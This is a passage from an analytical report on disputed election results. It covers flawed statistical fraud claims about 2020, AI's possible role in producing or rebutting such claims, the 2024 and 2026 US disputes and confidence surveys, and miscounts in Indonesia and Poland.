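A score of 477 is far above the usual threshold for significance, about 2, but it only rules out the idea that Biden and Clinton had the same expected number of votes, which nobody believed. Turnout had risen by more than a third in Arizona, and some people had changed their minds about Trump. Cicchetti never calculated the probability that Biden won honestly. Eggers and colleagues applied the same test to state results in presidential elections since 1960, and it would have classed 1,488 out of 1,498 as fraudulent.

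Shiva Ayyadurai, a former US Senate candidate, made a subtler mistake in a YouTube video that drew more than a million views. Michigan voters could tick one box for a whole party or choose candidates one by one. For each precinct in four counties, Ayyadurai took Trump's share among voters who chose candidates individually, subtracted Trump's share among those who ticked the party box, and plotted the difference against the party-box share. He argued that an honest count would give a flat line, but the line sloped downward, and he concluded that machines had moved votes from Trump to Biden.

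An honest count should produce a downward slope. Both shares are rough measures of how much a precinct likes Trump. Where the straight-ticket share is unusually high, it probably overstates his support a little, so the other share tends to be lower. Where it is unusually low, the other tends to be higher. This is regression to the mean, the reason that students with the best marks on one test usually do slightly worse on the next. In algebra, if *X* is the straight-ticket share and *Y* the other share, then

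slope of (*Y* − *X*) on *X* = slope of *Y* on *X* − 1

The result is negative whenever the slope of *Y* on *X* is below 1, as it normally is when *X* is a noisy measure.

Ayyadurai's method would also imply that Trump stole votes from Biden if it were applied to Biden's share of the vote. Suppose Trump gets 80% of straight-ticket votes and 70% of other votes in one precinct, and 30% and 38% in another. Ignoring minor parties, Biden gets 20% and 30% in the first, and 70% and 62% in the second. Each candidate seems to lose votes where he is strong, Trump by ten points in the first precinct and Biden by eight in the second. Eggers and colleagues found the same downward slope in many Alabama counties in 2008, an election Ayyadurai had offered as an example of a clean one.

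Unusual returns can still be a good reason to investigate. In 2018, the Republican Mark Harris led by 905 votes in North Carolina's ninth congressional district. In one county he had won 61% of the mail ballots, although registered Republicans had cast only 19% of them. Investigators then found witnesses who described how a political operative working for Harris had paid people to collect ballots illegally. The state board refused to certify the result and ordered a new election. The unusual returns had led to testimony that did not depend on the statistics, which Trump's statisticians never had.

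### What AI would make cheaper

Trump's side collected suspicious-looking incidents with little effort, because voters and poll watchers with phones went looking for them. AI could now search days of footage from counting rooms for anything that looks odd, or fabricate incidents. It would have added little in 2020, when Trump's side already had many incidents but little good evidence. AI would make more difference in a race like Pratt's against Healy, where only a few volunteers might be watching the count.

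Affidavits took more work, because lawyers had to find witnesses, interview them and draft statements. They filed hundreds of pages in Michigan alone, and haste led to mistakes. An affidavit in a Georgia lawsuit listed places in Minnesota as Michigan precincts with more votes than voters. AI can draft an affidavit in minutes and would probably catch such an error, so a weak case might look stronger for longer. But a real person still has to have seen something that matters and swear to it, at the risk of prosecution for perjury. In November 2020 a Detroit judge rejected a set of claims largely because the witnesses had misunderstood routine procedures, and better drafting would not have changed what they saw.

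AI probably saves the most work in producing statistical claims. In 2020, claiming an anomaly required someone who could assemble returns and run regressions, and Texas did not file its case until five weeks after the election. Someone with no training can now have an AI agent test hundreds of patterns in an afternoon. At the usual 5% significance level, about one in 20 tests will give a significant result even when nothing is wrong. The economist John Lott's claim about absentee ballots in Georgia and Pennsylvania was already fragile. Eggers and colleagues found that his conclusion reversed if he listed the counties in a different, equally reasonable order.

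AI also reduces the work of rebutting accusations, which used to take more effort than making them. The journal received the paper by Eggers and colleagues in February 2021 and published it that November, a year after the election. An AI model could run most of the paper's checks within an hour of a claim appearing, though a skeptical voter may not trust an automatic rebuttal any more than an automatic accusation.

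Video is where 2020 least resembles the fears about AI, because the most damaging clips were real. In December, Trump's lawyers showed Georgia legislators security footage of election workers in Atlanta pulling containers from under a table, and described them as suitcases of illegal ballots. They were ordinary ballot containers, which the workers had packed earlier in the evening. Someone had to get the footage, find a suggestive stretch and cut away the context. AI reduces the work of searching footage, and reduces the work of fabricating it much more. But a real clip with a false caption has an advantage over a fake, because no forensic test can expose it. Officials had to explain what happened over the whole evening, and by then strangers were threatening two of the workers, whom Trump's allies had named.

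Researchers have also begun to use AI to save labor. The Election Integrity Partnership needed a large staff to follow rumors as they happened. Prochaska and colleagues later had a small OpenAI model summarize up to 1,000 tweets for each rumor, and people then identified the recurring elements.

AI tools would not have supplied Trump's influence and money, which mattered most in 2020. He said the election had been stolen before the evidence offered for that claim existed, and he could phone a canvasser, summon legislators and call a crowd to Washington. Donors gave his political operation about $250 million after the election, much of it in response to appeals about fraud. A losing candidate for county clerk would lack that influence and money even with excellent AI tools, though the tools might help attract a powerful ally.

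Trump also turned out to be a challenger who could fail and still compete again. He lost every important case, but he ran again and won in 2024. Others faced worse consequences. Courts disbarred or suspended several of his lawyers, and prosecutors charged more than 1,500 people over January 6, although Trump gave nearly all of them clemency on his first day back in office. Cheaper paperwork would have made little difference to Trump's own decision to contest the result in 2020.

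### New rules and expensive settlements

Congress tried to close the legal gaps that Trump's lawyers had used. The Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022 states that the vice president's role in the count is ministerial, with no power to decide disputes over electors. An objection now needs the support of a fifth of each chamber, rather than one senator and one representative. The act also requires each state's governor, or another official named in state law, to certify electors by a fixed date, and lets presidential candidates quickly challenge a failure to do so before a three-judge federal court.

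These rules make it harder to attempt another January 6 through Congress, whatever people believe about the vote. They do not apply to races like Pratt's, and they do little about county boards that refuse to certify results, as some have since 2020. They also rely on courts and governors being more trustworthy than a vice president. If a governor certified the wrong winner and the courts failed to correct it, the higher threshold would make it harder for Congress to fix the mistake.

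Some of the people and companies that had spread the claims lost or settled defamation suits. Fox News paid Dominion $787.5 million in 2023 to settle a suit over broadcasts that accused the company of rigging the election. Newsmax, a smaller conservative network, agreed to pay Dominion $67 million and another voting company, Smartmatic, $40 million. A jury ordered Rudy Giuliani, Trump's lawyer, to pay $148 million to the two Atlanta election workers, who later settled with him.

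Such sums give broadcasters a strong reason to check a claim before airing it. But the plaintiffs could identify who had accused them, and most of the defendants had money. A county clerk shown in an AI-generated video posted by an anonymous account would have neither advantage. Networks can also avoid liability and still air the story by claiming vaguely that "they" stole the election, which defames nobody in particular.

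### The federal government reopens 2020

After Trump returned to office, federal investigators began treating the 2020 result as unsettled. On January 28, 2026, FBI agents searched Fulton County's election center and took ballots and other records. In March, the FBI subpoenaed Maricopa County's 2020 election records from the Arizona Senate, which had ordered the 2021 review (Hupka, 2026, *FBI subpoenas 2020 election records from Maricopa County, Arizona*). *Trump's investigations of the 2020 election* (Nissenbaum, 2026) argues that Trump is preparing to question his party's next defeat.

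The FBI planned to assign 260 analysts and other staff to the Georgia investigation, each with about 708 records to check by July 17, according to a memo described in the AJC's *FBI directs hundreds of analysts to its probe* (2026). That is roughly 184,000 checks, and AI could now do many of them. *Judge orders Fulton County to give 2020 records to State Election Board* (Groves, 2026) reports that prosecutors had not charged anyone ten months after the search.

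The absence of charges is some evidence against large-scale fraud, since the investigators have the ballots and a strong incentive to find it. They were still investigating on November 20, when they interviewed Richard Barron, who ran the county's elections in 2020. According to *Trump's FBI is still probing Fulton County's 2020 election results* (Mock, 2026), Barron told reporters that the investigators seemed to be relying on activists' claims about trivial matters and looking for "a record-keeping error". Barron is defending his own work, and Mock's outlet, Democracy Docket, belongs to a Democratic election lawyer. But Fulton County did make record-keeping errors, as Stark showed, and a prosecution over one could easily look like confirmation that someone stole the election. One of the interviewers was Dan Bishop, a federal prosecutor who entered Congress by winning the rerun in North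 Carolina's ninth district.

Courts have ruled for both sides. Federal judges let the FBI keep the ballots, but in July a federal court blocked a subpoena for the personal details of everyone who worked on the county's 2020 election, and the Justice Department's appeal is pending. Georgia's Republican-majority State Election Board had separately sought records from the county for more than two years, according to PBS News' *Georgia's Fulton County ordered to give copy of 2020 election records* (2026). On November 24 a county judge ordered officials to give the board unredacted digital copies of the seized material. The next day she suspended the order until the county's appeal is over, according to WSB-TV's *Fulton County wins emergency stay in fight over unredacted 2020 election records* (2026).

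The county's main objection is that the copies could reveal how individuals voted. Groves reports that a Princeton researcher used AI this year to exploit a weakness in Georgia's voting system and said the method could expose some people's votes with high confidence. If ballot images can reveal individual votes, officials will have a good reason not to let losing parties check them with their own software, and people who already suspect fraud will be able to point to another refusal.

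## The US elections of 2024 and 2026, and what surveys show

The losing side accepted the result of the 2024 presidential election much more readily than in 2020, even though almost anyone could by then make a convincing fake photograph or clone a voice. Kamala Harris conceded to Donald Trump the day after the vote, and on January 6, 2025 she presided over the congressional count that confirmed her defeat. No member of Congress objected. Easy fabrication was therefore not enough to make the losers reject the result. The difference from 2020 probably had little to do with AI, because this time the loser was willing to concede.

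### Fraud claims change sides

Trump had been ready to dispute the result. On the afternoon of election day he posted about "massive cheating" in Philadelphia, which a Republican on the city's election board promptly denied. After he won, he and most of his allies dropped the subject. His campaign had urged supporters all year to make the result "too big to rig", and people who believed in widespread fraud could use that slogan to accept the victory, supposing that Democrats had cheated again but not enough to win.

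Some of Harris's supporters then began to look for fraud. A popular early claim was that 20 million votes had gone missing since 2020. Posts making this claim compared the final 2020 count with the 2024 count while California and other states were still counting. The final gap was only a few million. Some Trump supporters used the same figure of 20 million to argue that the extra votes in 2020 had been fake.

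The most sustained effort came from the Election Truth Alliance, a nonprofit that volunteers founded after the election. Its best-known claim of an anomaly concerned early voting in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. The group plotted Trump's share of the vote on each machine against the number of ballots the machine had handled. His share varied widely among machines with few ballots and was higher and more uniform among busier ones. The group said this was consistent with software that started to shift votes once a machine had handled a few hundred ballots.

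Honest machines would also produce the narrowing. If a share *p* of the voters at a site support Trump, his share on a machine with *n* ballots will typically differ from *p* by about

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* at 60%, the formula gives about 7 percentage points for 50 ballots and 1.5 points for 1,000. It doesn't explain why Trump did better on busy machines, but those tend to be at busy sites, where the voters may differ from those at quiet ones. His campaign also encouraged early voting in 2024, after he had attacked it for years.

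The group also pointed to "drop-off", meaning that Trump received more votes than Republicans lower on the same ballot. Many people vote only for Trump and leave the rest of the ballot blank, and others split their tickets. Democrats won Senate races in four states that Trump carried. As with the statistical claims of 2020, the data did not fit a simple assumption about how people vote, but they did not show that anyone had changed a vote.

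None of this proves that the machines counted the votes correctly. But Nevada's machines keep a paper record, and checking it by hand, as the Election Truth Alliance asked, is the right way to settle the question. Leading Democrats did not take up the Alliance's claims. A version of them was still circulating two years later. *Trump Claiming Midterms Were Rigged*, from the anonymous newsletter This Will Hold (2026), argued that the best way to vindicate the 2026 results was to prove the 2024 data false.

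The most contested result of 2024 was for a seat on North Carolina's supreme court. Allison Riggs, the Democratic incumbent, beat Jefferson Griffin by 734 votes out of about 5.5 million, and recounts confirmed her lead. Griffin asked the courts to throw out more than 60,000 ballots, mostly because the voters' registration records lacked an identification number. He did not show that these voters were ineligible, and many had followed all of the officials' instructions. State appeals judges partly agreed with him. In May 2025, a federal judge appointed by Trump ruled that the state could not change the rules after the vote. Griffin conceded two days later, six months after the election.

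Griffin's case rested on a comparison of databases, a close margin and a legal theory that some judges found plausible. He did not need a fake or a story about fraud. This fits the models' prediction that a challenge is worthwhile when the race is close and the challenger has a real chance of success.

### Trump accepts the 2026 result, then doubts it

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results* (Robinson, 2026) gives their totals as 56 of the 100 Senate seats and 259 of the 435 House seats, though other tallies differ slightly.

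Trump phoned CBS News (2026) that night to congratulate the winners. Political Wire's *Trump Congratulates Democrats* (2026) quotes him as saying that he looked forward to working with them and that Republicans would have won if he had been on the ballot. He also said he would accept the results, and he blamed his party's candidates for the losses. According to The Korea Times' *Trump deflects blame for midterms rout but says accepts results* (2026), he said Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had lost because Abbott had become a Republican in name only.

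His acceptance lasted less than a week. On November 7 he reposted claims that pointed to odd-looking data, and on November 9 he asked whether anybody really believed the election was "honest". He said the polls could not have been so wrong, complained of early-voting "dumps", and blamed the machines. Cohen (2026) explains in *‘All about the machines’* that in some key Senate races Democrats had received enough early votes to win before the polls opened on election day. In 2020, by contrast, Trump had complained that Democratic votes arrived suspiciously late.

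Fewer people joined Trump in disputing the results this time. Ali Alexander, an organizer of the 2020 "Stop the Steal" protests, announced two days after the vote that the defeat was legitimate and that his movement would not protest. Michael Flynn, Trump's former national security adviser, told Trump in an open letter to stop shifting blame. Cohen (2026), in *'Too big to rig'*, also lists the podcaster Megyn Kelly and a Defense Department data analyst, Jennica Pounds, among those who suggested the results were legitimate. News From The States' *Election denialism losing steam as Trump flip flops on accepting midterm results* (2026) reports that a county official in Arizona warned fellow Republicans the day after the election that denialism had to stop.

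Seth Keshel, an activist known for statistical claims about the 2020 election, also argued against fraud theories. He wrote that 2026 lacked the pattern of new votes that had made him suspicious in 2020. He had wrongly expected Republicans to keep the Senate, but he did not treat the surprise as proof of cheating. However, he accepted the 2026 result by applying the same test that had led him to reject the 2020 result, so his reasoning does not challenge his belief about 2020.

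In a passage quoted by Political Wire's *Too Big to Rig* (2026), the writer Andrew Egger argues that the Democratic wave overwhelmed whatever Trump might have planned. He writes that fears of another attempt to steal an election "popped like a soap bubble" and that one of Trumpism's "darkest elements" has been "smashed for good". He is plausibly right about the wave, since the models also predict that a landslide leaves the loser little to gain from a confrontation. One landslide does not show that the threat is gone for good, however. Days before the election, Talking Points Memo described a scenario in which a few thousand votes in one state decided control of the Senate and the Justice Department joined the fight over certification. The 2026 election did not test that scenario, but a narrow race in 2028 could.

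### Two attempts to stop certification

In Alaska, the Justice Department sued before the election to block certification of the state's Senate race if the Republican incumbent, Dan Sullivan, lost. Wang (2026), in *Judge tosses Trump's attempt to block Alaska Senate results*, calls the suit highly unusual. A second man named Dan Sullivan was on the ballot, and Republicans said his presence was a fraud meant to confuse voters. A federal judge dismissed the case just before election day. Ruskin (2026), in *Judge tosses DOJ lawsuit that sought to block election results*, reports that federal officials had offered "no workable plan" for identifying confused voters.

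Seeking to block the result only if one side lost has some logic, even though it looks damning. If confusion cost Senator Sullivan some votes and he won anyway, it did no harm. But it also did not change the outcome if he lost by more votes than his namesake received. According to the final figures in *Alaska certifies Democratic Senate win, starting clock for next wave of challenges* (Hutzler, 2026), the Democrat, Mary Peltola, beat the senator by about 12,000 votes, and the second Sullivan received 4,767. Peltola had 50.14% of the total, so the senator would have lost by about 800 votes even if he had received every vote that went to other candidates.

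Republicans still had some reason to be annoyed, because a report alleged that Peltola's campaign had worked to recruit the second Sullivan. The campaign denied it, and Peltola said she knew nothing about him. Running a candidate with a confusing name is legal, but voters can reasonably resent it. After the suit failed, the administration turned to a criminal investigation and reportedly assigned at least 50 FBI agents to it. Alaska certified the result on November 23, two days early. Sullivan had not conceded by then and had until December 3 to file an election contest.

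In Texas, the Republican Party of Potter County cited AI as a reason to doubt the election result. It sued on October 27 to stop the state from certifying the result unless officials hand-counted every paper ballot. According to *Trump-appointed judge tosses Texas GOP lawsuit seeking to block election certification* (Rivas, 2026), the party first argued that AI, foreign interference and hacking made the state's audits inadequate. After the election, it added a plaintiff who had lost a House race by about 70% to 27%. It also shifted its main argument to how counties investigate mismatches between ballots and voter records, including a gap of more than 4,000 in Harris County.

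Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk, a Trump appointee, dismissed the case on November 24. He called the hacking claims "speculation layered on speculation" and noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that an adversary had ever affected a single Texas ballot. He ruled that they lacked standing because they had not suffered a concrete injury of their own, so he didn't decide whether the audits were good enough. A candidate who lost by 43 points was poorly placed to raise that question, but it is a fair one because Texas hand-checks a fixed sample of precincts however close the race is.

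The suit shows how AI can weaken acceptance of election results even when no one uses it. A losing side can point to what AI might do to voting machines, and improvements in AI make the suggestion sound more credible each year. Officials cannot prove that no hacker ever entered a system, but they can check paper ballots, and a good check will catch a changed outcome whether a person or an AI model altered the totals.

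Much of the detailed reporting on these disputes comes from Democracy Docket, a Democratic-aligned site. It freely uses labels such as "election denier", but readers can easily check court rulings and official vote totals. The site also reported a case that could trouble Democrats, in which a court let a Miami election official help with a recount after the official had said the Republican had won.

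### Six Colorado counties

Colorado's secretary of state, Jena Griswold, certified the statewide results on November 27. Republican members of the canvass boards in Arapahoe, Boulder, Douglas, El Paso, Gunnison and Jefferson counties had refused to sign, but this had no legal effect because only a majority of each board is needed. Each board consists of the county clerk and one representative of each major party. In Michigan, two Republicans can deadlock a county board.

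Some of the members gave little or no explanation. The Arapahoe member gave no public reason, and when asked about a similar refusal after the summer primary, he said he didn't owe anyone an answer. The Jefferson County party chair said he could not get an answer to a question but, according to Robinson, would not elaborate.

Boulder's Republicans argued that the risk-limiting audit covered only races "won by wide margins", and that the board could not verify the chain of custody, the signature checks, the system logs or the security of the software. The board member said he had no evidence of wrongdoing, but he objected to vouching for a system he had no power to inspect. According to Hausmann (2026), in *Local Colorado officials won't certify midterms, showing denialism's hold on GOP*, he was also concerned about the Albert sensor, a device that monitors election offices' networks for intrusions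 and plays no part in counting votes.

The complaint about margins is partly justified. By the formula given earlier, a clean comparison audit at a 5% risk limit needs about 16 ballots for a race won by 40 points and more than 600 for a race won by one point. An audit whose sample size depends on a lopsided race may therefore provide little evidence about a close one. Auditors record the other contests on the ballots they draw, which offers some protection but may not be enough to meet the risk limit. Colorado could fix this by auditing its closest races, and the very closest already go to an automatic recount.

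The complaint about software is weaker, because the audit compares paper ballots with the machine's record, so nobody has to trust the software in the audited races. The audit does not cover custody or signatures. That matters a good deal in Colorado, where nearly 95% of voters used mail ballots (Patti Brown, 2026, *Colorado certifies November election results; nearly 2.74 million ballots cast*). But other people check custody and signatures, including teams of Democratic and Republican election judges. Boulder's clerk accused the refusers of insulting those judges.

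Even where the objection is right, it is a reason to change the law rather than to refuse to sign, because the board's job is to check the returns. Jefferson County's clerk, Amanda Gonzalez, who will succeed Griswold, said that neither party had reported a problem with the outcomes. Refusals have also become routine in Colorado. Canvass-board members refused in 2023 and 2024, and one did so in Arapahoe in 2025. Because refusals now happen almost regardless of the election, they reveal little about the count, and a member who found a real error might struggle to be taken seriously.

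### What the false claims were made of

Most of the fraud claims of November 2026 began with real events. In Westchester County, New York, a ballot-scanning malfunction delayed the count until at least the next day, and people online blamed Democrats. Deccan Chronicle's *US Midterm Polls* (2026), an Associated Press fact-check, quotes the area's Republican congressman as saying there were "no shenanigans". In Fulton County, Georgia, voters received texts that falsely said polling places had changed. Election watchdogs could not say who sent the texts or whether the senders meant to deceive.

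Other claims used genuine returns. Lauren Boebert, a Republican congresswoman from Colorado, was trailing when her campaign alleged "unusual voting patterns", according to Hutzler (2026), in *Colorado defends its elections after Boebert campaign alleges voting irregularities*. Griswold defended the count, and Boebert lost. Sorted by material, the best-known claims of the two elections look like this:

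| Material | Example | Did the claim depend on AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Real malfunction | Westchester scanners, 2026 | No |
| Real returns, misread | Early-vote "dumps", 2026; Clark County machines, 2024 | No |
| Unfinished returns | 20 million "missing" votes, 2024 | No |
| Messages from an unknown sender | Fulton County texts, 2026 | No |
| Fabricated video | Russian clip of ballots being destroyed, 2024 | No, since actors could stage it |

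These are prominent cases rather than a sample, so AI's share of all false claims can't be estimated from them. The clearest counts come from 2024. The News Literacy Project, a nonprofit that teaches people to judge sources, collected nearly 1,000 examples of election misinformation and found generative AI in about 6% of them. Edited or miscaptioned material was several times as common. Meta reported that AI content was less than 1% of the fact-checked misinformation on its platforms during that year's major elections around the world.

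Both figures could be too low. Fact-checkers can often identify a synthetic image, but they can rarely tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote a post. Similarly, if someone uses AI to search election returns for odd patterns, the resulting chart doesn't show that AI was involved. Image generators have also improved a great deal since 2024. But even if the true share was several times higher, most false claims that year were made without AI.

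### Denial without evidence

Matt Gertz of Media Matters, a progressive group that monitors conservative media, argues that fakes matter less if people no longer feel they need evidence. His example in *The right enters a post-proof era of election denial* is the June 2026 primary for mayor of Los Angeles, from which only two candidates would advance. Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star (no relation to the invented candidate in this report's running example), was second on election night but fell to third as officials counted mail ballots over the following week. A poll in late May had also put him third, with 22%.

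Kelly, who accepted the Democratic landslide five months later, called the result cheating and said proof would have to wait for an investigation. Carl Higbie, a Newsmax host, admitted he could not prove in court that anything illegal had happened, but said the government had a duty to make him trust its system. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said some efforts were so far "upstream" that nobody could prove them. In 2020, by contrast, Trump's allies had pointed to suitcases, marker pens and voting machines as evidence.

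Gertz thinks the defamation suits over the 2020 election led broadcasters to stay vague. He also points out that nobody can refute a feeling. If he is right, both fabricated evidence and careful fact-checking will matter less than many people expect.

He overstates the change, however. He chose striking examples from the media that his group exists to criticize, and people still offered evidence in November. Trump cited early votes, Boebert's campaign cited patterns, and the Texas plaintiffs cited mismatched totals. Some complaints also had substance. California's count is slow, and Johnson's comparison with India's much faster one deserves an answer. Higbie is right that officials owe the public evidence, but he should also say what evidence would satisfy him.

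AI did play a small part in Los Angeles. Gertz says that AI-generated videos helped bring Spencer Pratt national attention, and that supportive commentators convinced themselves he could win. If so, the videos may have weakened acceptance of the result even if they contained no claims of fraud, because people who expect their candidate to win are more likely to find a defeat suspicious.

### How much confidence depends on winning

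Before the 2020 and 2024 elections, the Pew Research Center asked voters whether they expected the elections to be run well. Afterwards, it asked whether they had been. The table gives the share who answered at least "somewhat" well.

| Supporters of | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden, 2020 (won) | 72% | 94% | +22 |
| Trump, 2020 (lost) | 50% | 21% | −29 |
| Harris, 2024 (lost) | 90% | 84% | −6 |
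| Trump, 2024 (won) | 57% | 93% | +36 |

One way to measure the winner effect is to subtract the losers' change in confidence from the winners'. The difference was 51 points in 2020 and 42 in 2024. In 2020 more than half of it came from losers becoming less confident, while in 2024 nearly all of it came from winners becoming more confident.

Political scientists knew of the effect long before Trump. *Partisanship and Confidence in the Vote Count* (Michael Sances and Charles Stewart, 2015) examined surveys from 2000 onward and found that people trusted the count more when their party had won. The fall in trust in 2020 was unusually large, most likely because Trump told his supporters that someone had stolen the election, whereas Harris conceded within a day of the 2024 election. But the two groups of voters also differed beforehand, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of what the candidates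 said.

Confidence in the election collapsed among the losing side's voters in 2020, before generative AI was widely available, and held up well in 2024, the first presidential election after it was. This counts against a simple prediction that AI makes losers less likely to trust elections. AI could still have lowered their confidence slightly in 2024, but its effect was evidently small compared with the effect of who lost and how they behaved.

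In MIT's Survey of the Performance of American Elections, voters report their confidence in the count separately for their own ballot, their county, their state and the country. Confidence is usually highest for their own ballot and lowest for the country as a whole, which they know about only from other people. In 2020, Republicans trusted their own state's count much more if Trump had carried the state. The quality of election administration doesn't differ so consistently between states he won and states he lost, so evidently many Republicans were judging the count by its result.

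### Does confidence recover fully?

If voters' confidence in elections returns to its old level each time their party wins, that would suggest that most of the loss after a defeat is temporary. A pattern in which each recovery falls short of the last would be consistent with a gradual erosion of trust.

Pew's figures suggest that voters' confidence in an election shifts with whether their candidate wins. The share of Trump voters who said the election was run well rose from 21% after 2020 to 93% after 2024, about as high as the share among Biden voters four years earlier. Trump supporters' confidence before the vote was also slightly higher in 2024 than in 2020.

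Before elections, Gallup asks whether people are confident that votes across the country will be accurately cast and counted. Among Republicans, 44% were confident in 2020, 40% in 2022 and 28% in 2024. Their confidence kept falling even after their party won the House in 2022. Among Democrats, the figure rose from 74% in 2020 to 85% in 2022, then stayed about the same. Gallup's results may differ from those of other surveys partly because of the wording, since someone can expect poll workers to do a good job and still suspect that other people will cast illegal votes.

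Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, has asked in its surveys whether Biden was the rightful winner in 2020. Over the following years, only around three in ten Republicans said he was. Court rulings, audits and the passage of time hardly changed that share. Most Democrats accepted Trump as the rightful winner in 2024.

The two kinds of belief probably behave differently. Confidence in the latest count can recover almost overnight when a party wins, but a belief that a particular election was stolen can last for years, and supporters can return to it whenever their party loses again. Before the 2024 vote, many Republicans seem to have judged the coming election by what they believed about 2020. Two presidential elections are too few to show a trend, though, and Trump was a candidate in both.

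The 2026 midterms are a useful third case because Republicans lost while their own party held the White House and while well-known activists were telling them to accept the result. If Republican confidence is close to the 84% found among Harris's voters, that would suggest that 2020 was exceptional. A figure nearer 21%, after such a clear defeat, would be strong evidence for a ratchet.

### What survey answers miss

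Some people may tell a pollster that an election was stolen to support their side rather than because they believe it, which researchers call expressive responding. In *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud*, Matthew Graham and Omer Yair (2024) tried several methods of drawing out sincere answers and found that most Republicans who claimed fraud seemed to mean it. Sincerity is hard to test. Paying people for correct answers, for example, may only teach them to give the answer they think the researchers want. Winners can be insincere too, and some of the 93% of Trump voters who praised the 2024 election may just have been pleased that he won.

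Answers can also be sincere but ambiguous. A Democrat who calls an election unfair may be thinking of long lines, campaign spending or foreign propaganda rather than the vote count. People who distrust institutions may be less willing to answer surveys, which would make acceptance look higher than it is.

Beliefs do not translate directly into conduct either. In 2018, YouGov found that about two-thirds of Democrats thought Russia had tampered with the 2016 vote tallies, although no evidence supported this. Even so, losers' consent had not broken down. Hillary Clinton had conceded the day after the election, her party went on competing under the same rules, and nobody had stopped a canvass.

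Conversely, a few canvassers, secretaries of state or defeated candidates can delay a result that nearly everyone else accepts, and a national survey of 1,000 people will probably include none of them. High confidence also doesn't prove that the count was accurate. Pew's 93% might have been much the same if officials had certified the wrong winner in 2024.

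## Disputed counts in Indonesia, Poland and Venezuela

In July 2024, officials in Venezuela declared the wrong winner of a presidential election. The opposition could show this because it had collected printed results from most of the country's voting machines. Officials in Indonesia in February 2024 and in Poland in June 2025 also published wrong figures for some polling stations, but the errors were far too small to change the winner.

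### Indonesia's misread tally forms

Indonesians vote on paper, and poll workers count the ballots by hand at more than 820,000 polling stations. They write the totals on a form, and officials add up the forms level by level, which takes weeks. *Indonesia rushed out a vote-counting app for this year's election* (Anindya, 2024) reports that the long wait has led to charges of rigging and sometimes to violence. For the election of February 14, 2024, the election commission therefore introduced an app called Sirekap to publish early results from each station.

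Poll workers photographed the form with their own phones. The app then read the handwritten numbers using optical character recognition, which turns images of writing into text, and sent them to the commission's website. Its developers had trained it on handwriting samples they gathered themselves and on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

Marsudi Wahyu Kisworo, who testified for the commission, gave three reasons for the app's mistakes, according to the Indonesian Constitutional Court's *IT Expert Reveals Three Sources of Sirekap Issues* (2024). People write digits differently, and some leave the top of a 4 open while others close it. Many phones took dark or yellowish pictures. Folds in the paper also caused errors. The app was supposed to be 99% accurate, but he said it reached 93% at best in practice.

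Poll workers noticed the errors within hours. At one station in West Java, the website credited the frontrunner, Prabowo Subianto, with nearly 900 more votes than the 62 he had received. Indonesian polling stations serve at most 300 voters, so a simple rule could have rejected the number. A constitutional rights group told Anindya that the app had no such safeguard, and that the commission corrected many mistakes only after they went viral. Poll workers could flag a wrong number, but only the commission's local offices could change it.

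Five days after the vote, the commission said the app had misread presidential results from 1,223 of the 586,646 stations that had reported, or 0.2%, according to Jakarta Globe's *Technical issues cause discrepancies in vote counting machine data* (2024). The commission put the number for the legislative election at 4,167 stations. Kawal Pemilu, a volunteer group that checks the count, documented 7,681 discrepancies.

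The commission's 0.2% figure is hard to reconcile with its expert's testimony. If the app read each candidate's total correctly 93% of the time, the chance of at least one error among three candidates would be 1 − 0.93³, or about 20%. Even at 99% accuracy, it would be about 3%. The commission probably counted only the errors someone had noticed.

None of this affected the legal result, which came from the manual count. Marsudi told the court that the count would have been the same if Sirekap had never existed. The commission stopped updating the app's results on March 6, when less than 80% of polling stations had their results uploaded. Prabowo won with about 59% of the vote.

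The two losing candidates, Anies Baswedan and Ganjar Pranowo, cited Sirekap in their lawsuits. Ganjar's side called Hairul Anas Suaidi, who had built a program that repeatedly copied the commission's website. According to *Ganjar-Mahfud Witnesses Reveal Vote Inflation on Sirekap* (2024), published by Indonesia's Constitutional Court, he testified that between 23 and 28 million votes failed to match in his checks, while the candidates' percentages stayed fairly stable. He suspected that someone had turned invalid votes into valid ones.

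The mismatches were a good reason to ask questions, but the stable percentages were not suspicious. Once hundreds of thousands of stations have reported, a few thousand more will hardly move anyone's share. Hairul's program examined the website, not the manual count, so it could not show that the count was wrong.

On April 22 the Constitutional Court rejected both suits. It found no evidence of fraud but said the commission should improve Sirekap and have an independent body audit it before using it again. Three of the eight judges dissented, mainly over the government's distribution of social aid and the partiality of officials. Those complaints concerned how Prabowo had won his votes, so even a perfect app would not have resolved them. Both losers accepted the ruling. The commission used Sirekap again in regional elections that November.

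AI contributed to the dispute, though it did not count any ballots. A machine-learning system produced the misreadings, and they appeared when the public was watching most closely. The photographs let people catch its mistakes, which would have been much harder if the commission had published only the numbers.

Current models read handwriting much better, and volunteers could use them to check every photograph against the official totals. But with three candidates at 820,000 stations, an app that was 99.9% accurate would still get about 2,500 totals wrong, and Prabowo's opponents would need only a few striking errors to dispute the count. Marsudi suggested that people verify the numbers before the commission publishes them, and that would still be worth the delay.

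### Swapped results in Poland

Poland's presidential run-off on June 1, 2025 was much closer. Karol Nawrocki, backed by the opposition party Law and Justice, beat the government's candidate, Rafał Trzaskowski, by 50.9% to 49.1%, a margin of 369,591 votes. Trzaskowski conceded the next day, but his supporters soon noticed polling stations where Nawrocki had done implausibly well.

Some of the disputed counts in Poland were wrong. Commission 95, which ran a polling station in Kraków, reported 1,132 votes for Nawrocki and 540 for Trzaskowski, but the true totals were the reverse. In the village of Wieniec, officials swapped totals of 466 and 331. Prosecutors charged nine of those officials, who had skipped steps such as writing a draft by hand and checking the final figures against it, according to Notes from Poland's *Nine Polish election officials charged over vote count error* (2025). By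 April 2026, prosecutors had charged 90 people in connection with the election, according to a reply to parliament by Myrcha (2026), a secretary of state at the justice ministry.

Poland's Supreme Court (2025) had ballots from 24 commissions inspected and found wrong results at 15. Eleven commissions had swapped the candidates' totals, and four had miscounted. Correcting these errors reduced Nawrocki's lead to about 366,200 votes. In some cases the commission's chair had reported the mistake. The head of the National Electoral Commission thought tired officials had probably mixed up the figures while typing them into the computer system.

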